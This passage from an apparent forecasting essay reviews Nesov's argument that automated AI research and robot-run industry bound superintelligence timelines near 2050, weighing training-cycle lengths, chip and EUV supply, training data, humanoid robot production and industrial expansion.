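Ord's analysis supports Nesov's emphasis on the length of the cycle, but a long cycle doesn't guarantee slow progress. If AI became ten times as capable in each two-month generation, it would be a million times as capable after a year. Nesov's conclusion therefore also depends on each generation being only modestly better than the last. Nesov expects this because a model starts from what humanity already knows and can't get very far beyond that before it has to learn something new. That is plausible for a long chain of inventions, but nobody has measured how far a model could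 get in one generation once AI runs the whole process.

### Training AI to improve training

Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks the improvements could be large. Earlier in 2026 he expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, and he now expects it by 2030. Much of his case is that developers can easily check whether AI research has succeeded. AI companies mostly want a training method that works, which they can test by trying it, whereas mathematicians want to understand why something is true.

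A reader put part of this argument to Nesov. In the quoted passage, Patel proposes several exercises developers could use to train AI researchers. All but the last depend on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it didn't see in training. A program can calculate loss exactly.

- A model tries to reduce the compute needed to train a small model, the size of GPT-2 from 2019, to a given loss.
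- A large group of agents tries to train a model the size of GPT-3 to the lowest possible loss.
- A model predicts whether an improvement that works at 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, will still work at 10 billion.

The prediction exercise is meant to teach research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. It costs more than the small training experiments because somebody has to test the ideas at the larger size. Patel thinks leading companies could afford it.

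Patel cites Magic, a small AI company, as evidence that much room for improvement remains. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model before post-training, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic's run cost roughly $500,000. Patel thinks further improvements of several orders of magnitude are plausible.

Nesov answers that better taste doesn't remove the delay. A model with excellent taste might make a discovery by choosing good experiments, but it would still have to wait for the next round of training before it fully understood the discovery and could build on it. To make many successive advances quickly, it would have to learn its own inventions as fast as it produced them. That would require continual learning, which nobody has yet got to work well enough.

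This is a good answer about taste, but it doesn't deal with more efficient training. If an agent finds a way to train models with half the compute, the next run can use it without any model having to acquire a deep skill first. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut a two-month run to six days if the developer kept the model the same size. Agents can also test many ideas on small models without waiting for a new large one. Patel's proposal would therefore shorten the cycle itself, which is where the premise is weakest.

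Still, Magic's result is weak evidence of how much the leading laboratories could gain. Magic compared its method with those behind open-weight models, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may already use many similar improvements. Developers have also tended to use efficiency gains to build more capable models, more than to shorten training runs.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses another objection, from Cindy Wu, that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel replies that loss already measures progress in pretraining, and that developers could add other tests, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better network designs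 did. The main improvements to public datasets came from filtering and from producing artificial text, both of which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other subjects.

This reply is more convincing for pretraining than for the rest of the cycle. A lower loss shows that a model predicts text better, but not that it can run a chip factory or judge whether an experiment was worth doing. Developers would still need good tasks and graders for those skills, and METR found that models were poor at designing evaluations.

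### What each case does to the bound

A software-only explosion would bring superintelligence sooner, perhaps in the early 2030s, before robots and factories could affect the date. An upper bound still has to account for robots and factories, because even Eth and Davidson give a 40% to 70% chance that fully automating AI research won't cause such an explosion if the stock of chips is fixed.

Better software could also supply part of the thousandfold gain before progress slowed. In Eth and Davidson's example with *r* at 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in a year. If that shortened the cycle as much as thirty times more compute would, industry would have to supply only another factor of 33, or five doublings instead of ten. At one doubling a year, the bound would move from 2050 to about 2045. If software continued to double in efficiency every six months, it would supply the whole gain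 in five years. Nesov's timetable in effect assumes that this won't happen, which is cautious but reasonable for an upper bound, because algorithmic progress may slow along with the growth of compute.

Even with a modest speed-up, automated research would accomplish a lot by 2050. If it ran ten times as fast from 2032 onwards and never got any faster, it would do 180 years' worth of work in those 18 years.

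The most serious threat to the bound is that extra compute might not shorten the cycle enough. A two-month cycle made a thousand times faster would last about an hour and a half. Training adjusts a model repeatedly, and each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one, so adding chips can't shorten a run indefinitely. If the cycle can't be shortened enough, Ord's minimum generation time would limit Nesov's last step as well as a software-only explosion.

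The effect depends on the minimum length of a research cycle. Suppose automated industry matches human industry at the start of 2039, the late end of Nesov's range, and compute then doubles every year. Suppose also that the missing breakthrough needs 300 years of research at the original pace, and that research speeds up in proportion to compute until the cycle reaches its minimum length.

| Shortest possible cycle | Maximum speed-up of a two-month cycle | Research complete |
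|---|---|---|
| No minimum | No maximum | Late 2046 |
| One day | 60 times | Mid-2048 |
| One week | About 9 times | About 2076 |

A minimum cycle time of a day would hardly matter, but with a minimum of a week the bound would no longer hold for a breakthrough this difficult. The last row is somewhat pessimistic, because extra chips could still run more experiments in parallel and software might reduce the number of steps. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Those figures would show long before 2039 whether cycles get shorter as compute grows.

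## Projecting compute until human industry reaches its limits

Nesov's argument depends on robots only if people can't keep multiplying compute without them. Growth in compute is limited by money, chip factories and electricity, and a forecaster can estimate the size of future training runs from any of these.

### Calculating the size of a training run

The number of operations in a training run is

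*C* = *n* × *f* × *u* × *t*

where *n* is the number of chips, *f* is the number of operations each chip can do per second, *u* is the share of that peak speed the run achieves in practice, and *t* is its length in seconds. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, for example, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, with a combined peak of about 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. At 40% of that peak, a run of three and a half months (9.2 million seconds) comes to about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOPs.

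The difficult part is forecasting *n* × *f*, the total speed of the chips. One method multiplies what a developer can spend by the speed a dollar buys. Another multiplies the area of chips that factories print by the speed per unit of area and by the share of the chips that goes into one run. A third multiplies the available gigawatts by the speed per gigawatt. When the methods disagree, the lowest figure applies, because a developer needs the money, the chips and the power all at once.

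### The 2025 forecast, limited by money

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, started from spending.

| Year | Chips in a leading training system | Cost of the system | FLOPs in a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | not given | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
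| 2028 | not given | $140 billion | 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

The speed of these systems grew about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Speed per dollar grew only about 1.4-fold a year. Most of the remaining growth came from spending, which rose 2.35-fold a year between the 2024 and 2026 systems. At that rate a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable.

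Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as it gets cheaper. The time that a quantity growing *g*-fold a year takes to multiply by *F* is

ln *F* / ln *g*

From 2022 to 2028, the speed of a leading system would grow about 2,000-fold. If it then grew 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, which is how Nesov arrived at 2050.

A commenter on the post started from chip manufacturing instead and predicted a milder slowdown. For the next few years, they expected speed per unit of chip area to grow 1.35-fold a year, production of AI chips 1.65-fold, and the share of those chips used in a single run 1.5-fold. Together these give about 3.4-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure. The share can't rise forever, so the commenter left it out of the later forecast and assumed that production would grow 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold together.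 At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years, until about 2045.

Nesov found this plausible and reached nearly the same rate by looking at spending. The largest projects of the dot-com bubble cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI budgets also grow slowly after their boom, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, compute grows by a factor of about 1.55 a year.

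Commenters also noted that competition should reduce Nvidia's large profit margins. Nesov calculated that removing them would cut the cost of a training system by 60% at most, which would save less than three of the 22 years, and only once. Another comment was that the period could instead be longer, because the 1.4-fold annual gain in chips depends on companies spending more and more on research and may shrink if that spending levels off.

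### The 2026 forecast, limited by machines

Nesov has since revised these estimates, this time working mainly from power.

| Year | Power for the largest training run | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 gigawatts | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 2028 | 3 gigawatts | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| 2031 | about 10 gigawatts | 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> |

The 2026 and 2028 figures are lower than before, partly because Nesov now assumes that each year's model trains on chips installed earlier. He also now projects that growth will continue for longer, at almost fourfold a year until 2028 and about 2.2-fold a year until 2031, before slowing sharply around 2032. In 2024, Epoch AI judged in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOPs was feasible by 2030, only a year earlier.

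At about $50 billion per gigawatt, the 2031 system would cost $500 billion, more than three times the price at which Nesov had once expected spending to stall. In the new forecast, companies can afford this, and the growth stops because manufacturers can't make chips fast enough.

The world generates an average of about 3.5 terawatts of electricity, and Epoch AI put the average for the United States in 2023 at 477 gigawatts. The 10-terawatt system needed for a thousandfold speed-up would therefore use almost three times as much electricity as the world now generates. At today's prices it would cost $500 trillion, more than four years of the world's economic output. Better chips would reduce both the power and the cost, but Nesov doesn't expect the speed per gigawatt to improve much.

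Even with 10 terawatts, today's methods could not make the 2031 run a thousand times shorter, because its steps must run in sequence and the chips need time to exchange results between steps. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would limit a run to between 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>32</sup> FLOPs, assuming that it lasts nine months at most. A run a thousand times shorter has time for a thousandth as many steps, which lowers the limit to 10<sup>29</sup> FLOPs or less, below what Nesov expects the 2031 model to need. Faster networks or larger batches of data per step could raise the limit. The last stage of Nesov's projection therefore needs engineers, human or artificial, to raise this limit as well as build more chips.

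### How EUV machines limit chip output

Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines in quantity. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, explained in a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel how the number of these machines limits compute.

A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are printed) made with the 3-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Each wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which adds up to 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips bring the total to roughly 2 million. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of chips therefore occupies about three and a half machines for a year.

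Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, a small fraction of the $50 billion cost of the finished gigawatt. AI companies could easily pay more for them, but ASML can't quickly build more. The mirrors come from the German optics company Zeiss, where Dylan Patel estimates that fewer than a thousand highly specialised people work on them. Thousands of other suppliers would have to expand too. Many chip companies remember earlier booms that ended badly, so at each stage of the supply chain they plan for somewhat less than their customers want.

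Dylan Patel expected about 700 EUV machines to be in use by 2030. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts of chips a year. At that rate, reaching 10 terawatts would take 50 years, and most of the chips would wear out or become obsolete long before the last ones were made.

ASML has since made more ambitious plans. In July 2026 it planned to increase its capacity, about 65 standard EUV machines that year, by 30% in 2027, and was considering another 30% increase in 2028 (ASML, 2026). Both increases together would bring capacity to about 110 machines a year, a rate that Dylan Patel had not expected until the end of the decade. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that the company announced in October that even this would not meet demand. ASML was looking for ways to expand further and had begun building a second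 large campus in Eindhoven.

Faster production raises the total number of machines slowly, because the machines already in use far outnumber a year's output. Suppose the world had 275 machines at the start of 2026 and ASML's output grows 30% every year until 2030. The total would then reach about 860 rather than 700, growing by roughly a quarter each year. This is slightly slower than the 1.3-fold growth in chip production in the milder forecast, though newer machines also print faster.

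Chip designers used to get much more computing speed from each wafer by shrinking transistors. Nesov thinks this source of growth is nearly exhausted, and adds that each new process needs more EUV passes per wafer, so total computing speed can't grow much faster than the number of EUV machines. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* thought this too pessimistic, and expected growth in transistor density to slow from about 1.25-fold a year to between 1.1-fold and 1.2-fold.

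Older factories could also make AI chips without EUV machines. Dylan Patel thinks companies might use these factories if they are desperate enough, but warns that the loss in performance would be larger than the chips' rated speeds suggest. A large model runs on hundreds of chips at once, and moving data between chips is much slower than moving it within a chip. Two recent generations of Nvidia chips, made with nearly the same process, differ by a factor of two or three in rated speed, but by a factor of about twenty when running some large models quickly.

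### Whether chipmakers and investors will respond

A reader of *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* objected that chipmakers would see the shortage coming. TSMC ran short of factory space in 2026 because it had expanded too cautiously, and it was unlikely to repeat the mistake for 2028. Google's chips could replace Nvidia's if Nvidia stumbled, and China was investing heavily. A second objection was that investors would not ignore a widely predicted trend and were already paying for more chip production.

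Nesov agrees that output will grow, but claims it will grow more slowly than in 2022–2027, because new factories still need EUV machines and Google's chips need them as much as Nvidia's do. Money also takes years to have its full effect. AI data centres existed before ChatGPT, but it took a few years after the first clear profits for construction to reach a trillion dollars a year.

Retiring old chips makes the slowdown sharper. Suppose AI chips last five years, so each year companies retire the chips they bought five years earlier. When purchases double every year, only 3% of new chips replace retired ones, and the rest add to the stock. When purchases grow by 25% a year, a third of new chips replace retired ones.

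Part of the recent growth also came from switching factory lines from phone and computer chips to AI chips. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI would use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which would leave little more to switch. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, has a similar problem because it takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory.

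China may do more than TSMC to weaken Nesov's case in the long run. Dylan Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not yet in volume. ASML took five to seven years to go from working machines to mass production. If Chinese companies take as long, a second large supplier would appear in about 2035–2037, too late to prevent a slowdown in 2032 but early enough to shorten it.

### Running short of training text

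Larger runs also need more text. Training takes about six operations for every parameter the model uses on every token it reads, so

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters in use and *D* the number of tokens. Developers get the best model for a given amount of compute by increasing both together. Leading models are now usually sparse, meaning that each token passes through only a small part of the network. They need more text for each parameter in use, and Nesov estimates the best ratio for very sparse models at about 240 tokens. Putting *N* = *D*/240 into the formula gives

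*D* ≈ √(40 × *C*)

The 2028 run would therefore ideally use about 900 trillion tokens and the 2031 run about 3,000 trillion. Nesov assumes that developers have about 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. That is less than a quarter of the ideal amount for the 2028 run and about a fifteenth for the 2031 run.

Developers can make up part of the difference by repeating data. An experiment that Nesov cites found that training on the same text about five times was almost as good as training on five times as much new text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. Nesov expects the 2031 model to be trained on its data about four times and to be about four times larger than it would be with unlimited text. So the shortage wouldn't stop the training run, but each extra unit of compute would improve the model less.

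Epoch AI was more optimistic about data. It estimated that developers would have between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion usable tokens by 2030, counting images, audio, video and repeated text. Models can also write new training text. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* pointed out that training on such text without careful selection makes models worse, but thought model-written text could work in mathematics and programming, where a program can reject wrong answers.

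### Spending and supply in late 2026

Spending shows no sign yet of levelling off. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before. The four companies planned to spend $720–740 billion that year. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, at least partly because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

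The research firm TrendForce expects capital spending by nine large cloud companies, including four from China, to rise 106% to $957 billion in 2026 and another 60% to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. These figures overstate the growth in compute because part of the increase pays for more expensive components, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

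Even 60% growth can't last long. Four more years of it would raise the nine companies' spending from $1.5 trillion in 2027 to almost $10 trillion in 2031, around a twelfth of the world's present economic output. They could pay for that only if AI were already doing a large share of the world's work. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that uncertainty about returns discourages companies from making such a large increase at once, since overestimating those returns would be extremely costly.

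Asian chip shares fell sharply in October over investors' doubts about returns and financing, while TSMC reported no sign of weaker demand (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). TSMC had checked its customers' finances and power supplies and still expected the chip shortage to get worse in 2027. A financial crash could bring the slowdown forward by several years, however many machines ASML builds.

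Chips have also replaced power as the main worry. In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to run short first. By January 2026, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, was saying that cloud companies had arranged their power years ahead and now considered TSMC's chips the bottleneck. One reason is that a chip factory takes two to three years to build, whereas Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months.

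TSMC is now expanding much faster than it used to. According to the Korean report, its capacity has historically grown by about 5–9% a year. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that the company has about 25 construction projects under way and has added another 3-nanometre factory that should start production in 2028. It plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, and analysts expect $75–90 billion in 2027. *台积电季度净利润创新高* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC expects its output of 2-nanometre chips, its most advanced, to double in 2027.

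These plans make an abrupt stop in 2028 unlikely, and they fit Nesov's 2026 forecast better than the 2025 one. They also suggest that chip production could grow 25% to 30% a year around the end of the decade. That is several times TSMC's historical rate, but far too slow to continue the growth of 2022–2026.

### What the remaining growth should buy

Developers' compute is projected to grow more than a hundredfold before the slowdown, from 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOPs in 2026 to 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> in 2031. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted a substantial increase in training compute during 2026 and large gains from it.

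Nesov has tried to describe the later gains by comparison with familiar models. Adjusted for sparser designs and the shortage of text, the 2028 model's effective pretraining compute would be about 20 times that of the 2026 model. Nesov expects it to surpass Anthropic's Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 surpassed the leading models of late 2025. The step from 2028 to 2031 would be about two-thirds as large. Nesov expects the models of the early 2030s to be "solidly in the very smart human range" but isn't sure that they will be much smarter than that. Such models could run the model-building cycle, as the argument requires, without being able to invent a solution to slow learning. This is an extrapolation from a handful of models, and a new training method could easily invalidate it.

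One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* thought that progress would slow later than compute, because companies would need two or three years to exhaust what they could learn with the chips they had. If compute slowed sharply in 2029, progress would become obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032. With the later slowdown that Nesov projects, the same delay gives 2034 or 2035.

The slowdown could then greatly delay any skill that AI still lacked. Suppose time horizons double whenever compute grows by a certain factor. If compute growth fell from 3.55-fold to 1.56-fold a year, a doubling that now takes 3.6 months would take about ten months. AI that would have taken two years to become able to run its own development would take almost six.

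### How long people would need without robots

The same growth rates show how much the bound depends on robots. If the largest training system has 10 gigawatts of power in 2031 and human industry keeps expanding, compute will eventually grow a thousandfold even without robots.

| Yearly growth after 2031 | Assumption | A thousandfold more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28-fold | Chip production grows 7% a year, in line with TSMC's history, and chip performance 20% | About 2059 |
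| 1.4-fold | Spending stays flat and compute gets cheaper at the past rate | About 2052 |
| 1.56-fold | Chip production grows 30% a year and chip performance 20% | About 2047 |

Nesov's automated industry reaches the same point in 2044–2050, so robots would hardly bring the date forward on the fastest of these assumptions. But that assumption requires people to increase chip production almost sixtyfold in about 16 years and to supply the specialists, mirrors and power stations needed. If production returned to its historical growth after the boom, people would need until the late 2050s, and robots would save roughly a decade or more. Even the slowest case depends on chips improving by 20% a year for almost three decades, which is doubtful if Nesov is right about transistors. If production grew by 7% a year and performance by 10%, the thousandfold increase would not come until about 2073.

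## Estimating how long industry takes to convert to robots

Nesov puts the point when general robots become useful for almost all physical work in 2030–2034, and the point when the industry they run matches human industry in 2034–2039. The earlier date depends mainly on whether AI can control a machine well enough. Robots could become useful quite suddenly, since a developer can send a better model to every existing robot overnight. The later date depends on how fast people can build factories, gearboxes and power stations.

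### What robots can do in late 2026

About five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, 11% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But as Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense.

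General robots have to cope with places and objects nobody has prepared for them. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure tested this in 30 rented homes around San Francisco Bay, where its humanoid robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. The robots had practised these chores elsewhere but had never encountered these homes or the toys, towels and bedding in them. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass, partial success earned no credit, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure.

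爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. In Figure's tests, a model with the same training on the chores but no pretraining on the company's recordings of human behaviour succeeded only 9% of the time.

The gap between 9% and 56% is more informative than the 56% alone. Figure found that success rose predictably as it added recordings, much as language models improve with more text, and it now collects about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or almost six years' worth a day. Still, a robot that completes each chore 56% of the time would complete three in a row only about 18% of the time if its failures were independent. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure itself cautions that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics.

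Factory work is easier because the company can arrange the surroundings. Salvador describes a ten-month pilot in 2025 at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where a Figure robot positioned more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers and improved the factory's wireless network. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reported that people were still faster than the humanoids in car factories in August 2026. Soft materials are also difficult. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that a robot separating two pieces of fabric distorts them if it grips too hard and drops them if it grips too gently.

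Most buyers don't yet want humanoids for their labour. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). Over 60% went to entertainment, research, teaching and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots.

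Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives one count of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000. Even 40,000 is less than a seventh of the number of ordinary industrial robots that factories install in half a year.

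### Why better AI should bring better robots

The company 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO. Owners can book a remote expert to supervise it through chores it can't yet handle alone. AI that could do every remote job could also do this supervision.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, makes the argument more generally. Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and a good sense of how objects will move. An AI with those skills needs only a machine to control, and a fairly simple one is enough. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

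This is good evidence that today's hardware could do far more under better control. It is weaker evidence about Nesov's AGI, because Binder counts continual learning among the skills that remote work requires, and Nesov assumes AI won't have it. A person operating an unfamiliar crane improves within the hour, but Nesov's AGI wouldn't improve until the next model. Nesov allows two to three years for making robots useful, which is enough time for 12 to 18 two-month model-building cycles. Each cycle can cover thousands of tasks at once but can only correct failures already observed, so developers need many robots working early on.

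Robots would be worth buying before they were as good as people. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of work around the clock. A robot half as fast would take twelve weeks. Frequent failures are more expensive than slowness, because somebody has to notice and correct them. When robots become useful therefore depends mostly on reliability, and a single test at 56% doesn't show how fast reliability is rising. The range of 2030–2034 is plausible if AI takes over engineering on time, but robot tests so far can't confirm it independently.

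### How fast people could make the robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how quickly robot production could grow from its current level if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that ordinary managers and workers run the factories, and they leave out any help robots could give in building more robots.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
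|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend for humanoids, since output is tiny and few buyers use them for productive work. They consider quadrupeds a better guide. Companies buy them for inspection and security, and Chinese manufacturers charge over 90% less than the American pioneer Boston Dynamics.

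To estimate how much a surge in demand would speed things up, they looked at past emergencies.

| Product | Yearly growth in output before | Yearly growth in output after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold |
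| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold |

In the cases judged most comparable, the yearly growth factor rose to 1.4 to 2.2 times its earlier value. Output of quadruped robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 2.2 gives about fivefold yearly growth, or a doubling every five months. The same method gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months for robot arms, drones and wheeled robots.

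Industry could convert to robots faster or slower than these precedents suggest. It could be faster because robots that replace human labour would be worth far more to their makers than artillery shells, or slower because wartime governments could order whole industries to switch products. Even with wartime pressure and government money, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

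Denain and Rivière also consider it realistic for a robot maker to get a new factory running in China in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. A new factory in the West usually takes at least two years, though a company can refit an existing car plant in six to ten months.

A factory should make roughly one humanoid a year per square metre of floor, about the same as for cars. Ten million humanoids a year would therefore require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The Chinese company UBTech opened a plant in September where it aims to make over 10,000 robots a year on 14,000 square metres, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). At that lower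 density, the estimate rises to about 28 factories, which is still manageable.

Precision reducers are harder to obtain. A reducer is a gearbox that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint, and a humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them. The design that Denain and Rivière examined uses six planetary reducers, for joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal ones, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Either supply would limit output to about 500,000 humanoids of this design a year, even if every reducer went into one.

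This limit is about 30 times 2025 output. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would become scarce at 1.25 million humanoids a year and servo motors at about 4.5 million, while cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful. Hands could make the shortage of reducers much worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies adopted a similar design, each robot might need three times as many reducers. But better software already lets robots do some precise tasks with simple grippers.

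Reducers are nevertheless much easier to make than advanced chips. Their tolerances are micrometres, not nanometres, and their makers don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think a surge could raise it by a factor of 10 to 30.

Their final estimate assumes that the surge starts at the end of 2027, when companies are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. They consider output of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck, especially with reducers. Wartime growth rates alone would have allowed 10–30 million. Nesov's surge comes several years later, so the length of the delay is more useful here than the dates. Manufacturers could probably be making several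 million humanoids a year three years after robots become useful.

### The comparison with cars and data centres

Nesov expects the conversion to end when the robot industry is about as large as the car industry, with sales of $2–3 trillion a year. At $30,000 per robot, this would be 67–100 million robots a year, close to the about 90 million cars now made each year.

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated how many robots the car industry could make if it made nothing else. The industry produces 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so if half of that capacity carried over, the factories could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the industry might reach that rate in under five years.

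Weight is a poor guide to how long conversion would take, because car factories have few of the parts that robots need most. Making a billion humanoids a year, with 20 reducers each, would require 20 billion reducers a year, more than a thousand times the current output of precision reducers. Todd mentions that some such part might become the bottleneck. If companies couldn't use car factories and robot output doubled every year, it would take about 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion.

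Combining the Epoch AI figures with Nesov's target gives a more cautious estimate than Nesov's three to five years. Suppose companies are making 10 million humanoids a year three years after the surge begins, which is the top of the plausible range, and output then doubles every 10 to 16 months. Annual output would reach 67–100 million after another 2.3 to 4.4 years, so the conversion would take five to seven and a half years in total.

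Robots that help to build factories would shorten this time. Matching human industry might also take fewer robots than Nesov's comparison implies. A robot that runs around the clock at human speed works as many hours as four full-time employees, so even 10 million robots a year would add the equivalent of about 40 million workers.

Nesov's other precedent is the growth of AI computing after ChatGPT. Chipmakers and their customers took five or six years to reorganise chip production around AI, slightly longer than Nesov allows for robots. Car companies can switch existing factory lines to a new product, as chipmakers did. Tesla is already converting the former NUMMI car plant in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus humanoid, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

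### Rebuilding the rest of industry

Robots need steel, machine tools, buildings and electricity to expand the production of compute, and an economy that mostly serves consumers makes too little of these to grow quickly. Binder models how long it would take to change this. The model uses the 2017 American input-output tables, which are official statistics showing what each industry buys from every other.

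The model divides the economy into 71 industries. Robots and AI replace all the workers at the outset, but every industry keeps its 2017 production methods, and people go on consuming as much as before. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. For every product, the economy must also satisfy

new investment ≤ output − inputs to other industries − replacement of worn-out equipment − consumption

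A computer then searches for the investment plan that builds up a fast-growing economy soonest. Over a long period, the best plan is nearly the same whatever product the planner ultimately wants more of, such as electricity or shoes. The plan is to expand the industries that make machines, metals and buildings first, and to increase output of the final product only near the end.

Machinery and metal production double within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity output grows most slowly, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. The table gives the years until electricity output reaches each multiple of today's level.

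| Assumptions | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI cost nothing; equipment runs for today's hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and AI have realistic costs; equipment runs for today's hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and AI have realistic costs; equipment runs day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

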